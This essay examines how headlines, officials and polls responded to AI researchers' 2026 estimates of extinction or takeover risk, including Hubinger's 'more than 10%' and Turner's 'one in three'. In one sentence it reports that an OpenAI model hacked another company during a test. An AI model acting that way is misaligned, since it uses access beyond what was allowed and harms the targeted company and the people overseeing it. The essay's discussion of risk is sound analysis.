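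Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act on human goals, replied that Coxon was right. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He considered the risk from current models low but worried about later systems that could improve themselves.

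Some headlines were accurate. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* included the speaker, the number and the ten-year timeframe. Its subheading added that the chance was slightly lower than the New York Jets' odds of reaching the American football playoffs. This comparison conveys well how often a 10% event happens, but it trivialises the outcome. The BBC's opening sentence, which Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) reproduces, was also accurate.

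Other outlets lost or changed part of the claim:

- CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* left the deadline out of its headline.
- Maxwell's headline turned "more than 10%" into 10%, and her summary added "without proper safeguards", a condition that wasn't in Hubinger's post.
- VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, had neither a number nor a deadline in their headline, and attributed the warning to "insiders".
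- 650 KENI's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026) replaced both the number and the decade with one word, though its summary included them.
- Scribner wrote that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance", which is equally true of Thorstad's 1 in 5 million.

Commentators also confused the two men's deadlines. Coxon's "end of the decade" is about 2030, whereas Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. Raw Story's *AI whistleblowers sound blaring alarm for end-of-decade doom* (2026) attributed the earlier deadline to three Anthropic researchers together. Shendruk, criticising Hubinger's number, described it as the chance of destruction "by 2030". If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be about 4% over the first four, so using the wrong date more than doubles the implied risk for that period.

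Even the careful headlines created an ambiguity by joining two of Hubinger's sentences. A "10% chance AI could kill all humans" might mean a 10% chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone, but Hubinger almost certainly meant a 10% chance that it will.

His view of current models was the most useful part to keep, because without it "more than 10%" seems to contradict the companies' own assessments. In an August safety report, Anthropic had said the risk of catastrophic harm from AI doing research on its own was low, though with less confidence than before. Both statements can be true because risk can change, just as "low risk" in early 2020 was accurate at the time but not a month later. Maxwell's summary did say that current risks were low, but anyone who read only the headlines would have missed it.

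### How officials and companies reacted

*The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AI researchers backed the warning and the Pentagon rejected it. By 11 September, a growing number of American lawmakers wanted new rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and testing. In Britain, the former minister Darren Jones proposed an international treaty on superintelligence. The European Union also wanted limits, according to *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026).

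Asked on 11 September whether he had concerns about extinction from AI, President Trump said, "No, I don't have any," and that he worried about losing the AI race, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Days later he called the fears a "hoax" and said the only guardrails needed were a smart president and the country itself, according to Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026).

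Company leaders mostly agreed with the warning. On 12 September Amodei published an essay in favour of slowing the growth of AI capabilities, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea.

Much of this was already under way before Hubinger's number appeared. In July, more than 1,300 AI workers signed a letter asking the US government for measures to slow the development of autonomous AI, and OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned. PBS News' *What to know about recent dire AI predictions and calls for safeguards* (2026) described the warnings as reviving a long-running debate.

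The officials' quoted remarks also depended little on the size of the number. Van Hollen's case for testing and Trump's objection would have been much the same whether Hubinger had said 2% or 40%.

### Turner's one in three

Alex Turner's two best-known estimates give the same probability for different outcomes. In a Guardian essay on 14 September, he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three, with no time frame in that passage. At a summit in India on 23 October, EconoTimes reports, he put the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at one in three. A takeover could leave people alive, and it could come after 2036. If both figures are exact, Turner must think that nearly any AI takeover would happen and kill everyone within ten years. More likely, he uses "one in three" as a rough expression of serious alarm about several related outcomes.

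Turner called the figure an intuitive judgement based on his experience, not the output of a formal model, and said the result "depends on what we do next". EconoTimes included the first point in its article, but its headline gave only his name, the number and the time frame.

Forecasters can distinguish between outcomes by giving each its own probability. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, did this in 2023. His estimates included a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He warned that his numbers varied from day to day.

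### The case against stating p(doom)

Shendruk mainly objects that a percentage makes an opinion seem more authoritative than it is. She calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Physics and long records support a weather forecast, and a century of flights supports the odds of dying in a plane crash, but nothing comparable supports an estimate of extinction by AI. She argues that readers are therefore trusting the speaker's reputation. She thinks averaging many experts' estimates doesn't help, because the individual estimates have no basis.

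In August 2026, Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives a probability of extinction from AI is "just making a wild guess", soon after giving his own estimate of 10% to 20%.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, best known for their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. A probability can come from the record of similar events, from a tested theory or from a forecaster's judgement. They think the first two are unavailable for AI, and that forecasters "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their judgement better than anyone else's. They also argue that a government restricting people's freedom should give them reasons they can examine, which a forecaster's intuition doesn't provide.

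The evidence partly supports them. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple trend extrapolation on the questions resolved so far, and the two groups still disagreed widely about the probability of extinction after months of debate. But these results are a stronger argument against relying on one person's estimate than against publishing a range of estimates with each forecaster's name and reasoning.

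Critics also ask who benefits from warnings about extinction. Shendruk suspects that they draw attention away from present harms and the companies that profit from those harms. The headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that individual readers were distracted in this way, but didn't test the effect on regulators. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, notes that the warnings came as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

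Coxon had anticipated the charge, writing that this was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives expressed more fear in private than in the press. It would also be odd marketing for a company's alignment chief to say that the company has no plan for controlling its future product. Still, frightening claims can make a product seem powerful, and some rules could hurt smaller competitors more than the companies that ask for them. A speaker's motives are a reason to check a claim carefully, but they don't show whether the probability is 0.4% or 10%.

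Benthall's more useful criticism is that a single figure hides what a government could act on. He uses a standard formula from risk analysis:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The hazard is the probability of a dangerous event, the exposure is the value of what could be lost, and the vulnerability is how badly the event would damage it. If the feared event is an engineered virus that AI helps someone design, the direct hazard comes from the virus. Benthall argues that someone might eventually design it without AI, so governments should invest in public health as well as regulate AI. Better vaccines would lower vulnerability no matter who made the virus. His argument is weaker if AI lets someone design the virus before the defences are ready, and it doesn't cover a takeover by AI itself, which he treats separately. But it shows why a figure like "10%" is more useful with an account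 of how the disaster would happen.

### The case for stating it

The usual reply is that people who refuse to give a number are still making a judgement, only one that is harder to see. When Trump said that people were raising concerns about things "that won't happen", he was in effect giving a probability close to zero, but he faced none of the questions about method that Hubinger did.

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2024 that a probability is a more exact way to say "fairly unlikely", and that using one doesn't imply any particular amount of evidence. He is right about what a probability means, but this doesn't answer Shendruk's worry about how readers interpret it, since many people take a percentage to be a measurement.

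Decisions also imply a number. Suppose a safety rule would cost the world $1 trillion and cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. If governments value each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, preventing certain extinction would be worth $8,000 trillion. The rule is then worth its cost if:

p × 0.1 × $8,000 trillion > $1 trillion

Under these assumptions, the rule is justified whenever the probability of extinction without it is above 0.125%. A government that accepts the assumptions but rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the risk is lower than that. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.4% would justify the rule, but Thorstad's estimate would not.

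Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense whichever estimate is right, and this approach works well for cheap measures. A $1 billion reporting requirement with the same effect would be worthwhile at any risk above about 1 in 800,000. Nearly every published estimate is higher than that, so officials can choose the requirement without settling on a number. They do need at least a rough estimate to decide on a long pause or a ban, because the cost is high enough that some published estimates would justify it and others would not.

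### Whether concern rose

Polls can show whether the public's response matched the headlines, but their questions differ too much for the results to form a single trend line. The table gives American results. YouGov conducted all three polls that asked the first question, including the one described in YouGov (2025). SmarterArticles gives details of the Yahoo News and Politico polls, and Jain reported the poll from The Argument, an online magazine.

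| Date | What the poll asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | How concerned people were that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| March 2025 | The same | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | The same | 43% |
| October 2025 (Yahoo News) | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| 29 May – 3 June 2026 (The Argument) | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
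| 13–15 September 2026 (Politico) | How big the risk is that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
| Published 30 September 2026 (Quinnipiac) | How concerned people were that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Wording and sampling can change poll results by at least as much as events do. The Yahoo News poll found 53% eight months before The Argument's poll found 27%, so the difference between The Argument's figure and Politico's 63% does not show that concern more than doubled in September. Even YouGov's identical question is hard to interpret, because "concerned" can mean that someone thinks extinction is likely or only that it would be terrible.

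News sites described the Politico poll of 2,064 adults differently. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) stayed close to the poll's question. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported perceived risk as fear, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported it as terror. The 63% included 17% who called destruction almost certain, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate risk, which they may have been calm about.

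Unease about AI in general was growing well before Coxon resigned. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Gallup (2026) reported that attitudes had worsened after improving for two years. In May, 71% of respondents told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too fast.

September's warnings may have added to this, but probably not equally across the political spectrum. Since 2023, concern about the end of humanity had grown among liberals but not among conservatives. In mid-September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). People's reactions to a number may therefore depend on their view of the speaker, as they did in the conservative focus groups that distrusted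 warnings from company chiefs.

The clearest before-and-after comparison is about AI in daily life, not extinction. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked in March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% said more harm, little changed from March. The warnings don't seem to have made people more pessimistic about the AI they use every day.

### Priority and behaviour

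Before September, many voters worried about AI without treating it as a priority. In The Argument's June poll, 25% of voters thought extinction by AI was likely but didn't rank AI among their top two issues. SmarterArticles also points out that AI was missing from a Gallup survey of national worries in March, but that is weak evidence because Gallup, not the respondents, chose the 16 topics to be rated.

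People also kept using AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of American adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. This figure counts anyone who has ever tried one, so it would hardly fall even if millions of people stopped. Someone who fears extinction can also reasonably keep using AI, since one person quitting wouldn't noticeably change the risk. In YouGov's early polling, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. This is some evidence against the idea that uneventful use makes people dismiss the danger, though frequent users may already have known more about AI.

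Political action is a fairer test of behaviour. The largest protest specifically about AI safety, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. It took place before the September warnings, so its turnout doesn't measure the response to Hubinger's number.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from 18 September, found that Americans mostly wanted AI slowed down but not stopped. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Eighty-six percent supported independent safety standards, even if they slowed development. These are ordinary demands for regulation and don't look like panic. People who put the risk anywhere from 1% to 30% could reasonably make them.

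Most people said they were concerned and legislators were writing bills, so the public response wasn't simple neglect. But the concern had required very little of people and, at least until June, had rarely affected how they ranked political issues. Whether that response is too weak depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is, and nobody agrees on that. If The Argument repeats its June question, a rise well above the 6% of voters who put AI in their top two issues would be better evidence of a lasting change than another poll showing that most people are worried.
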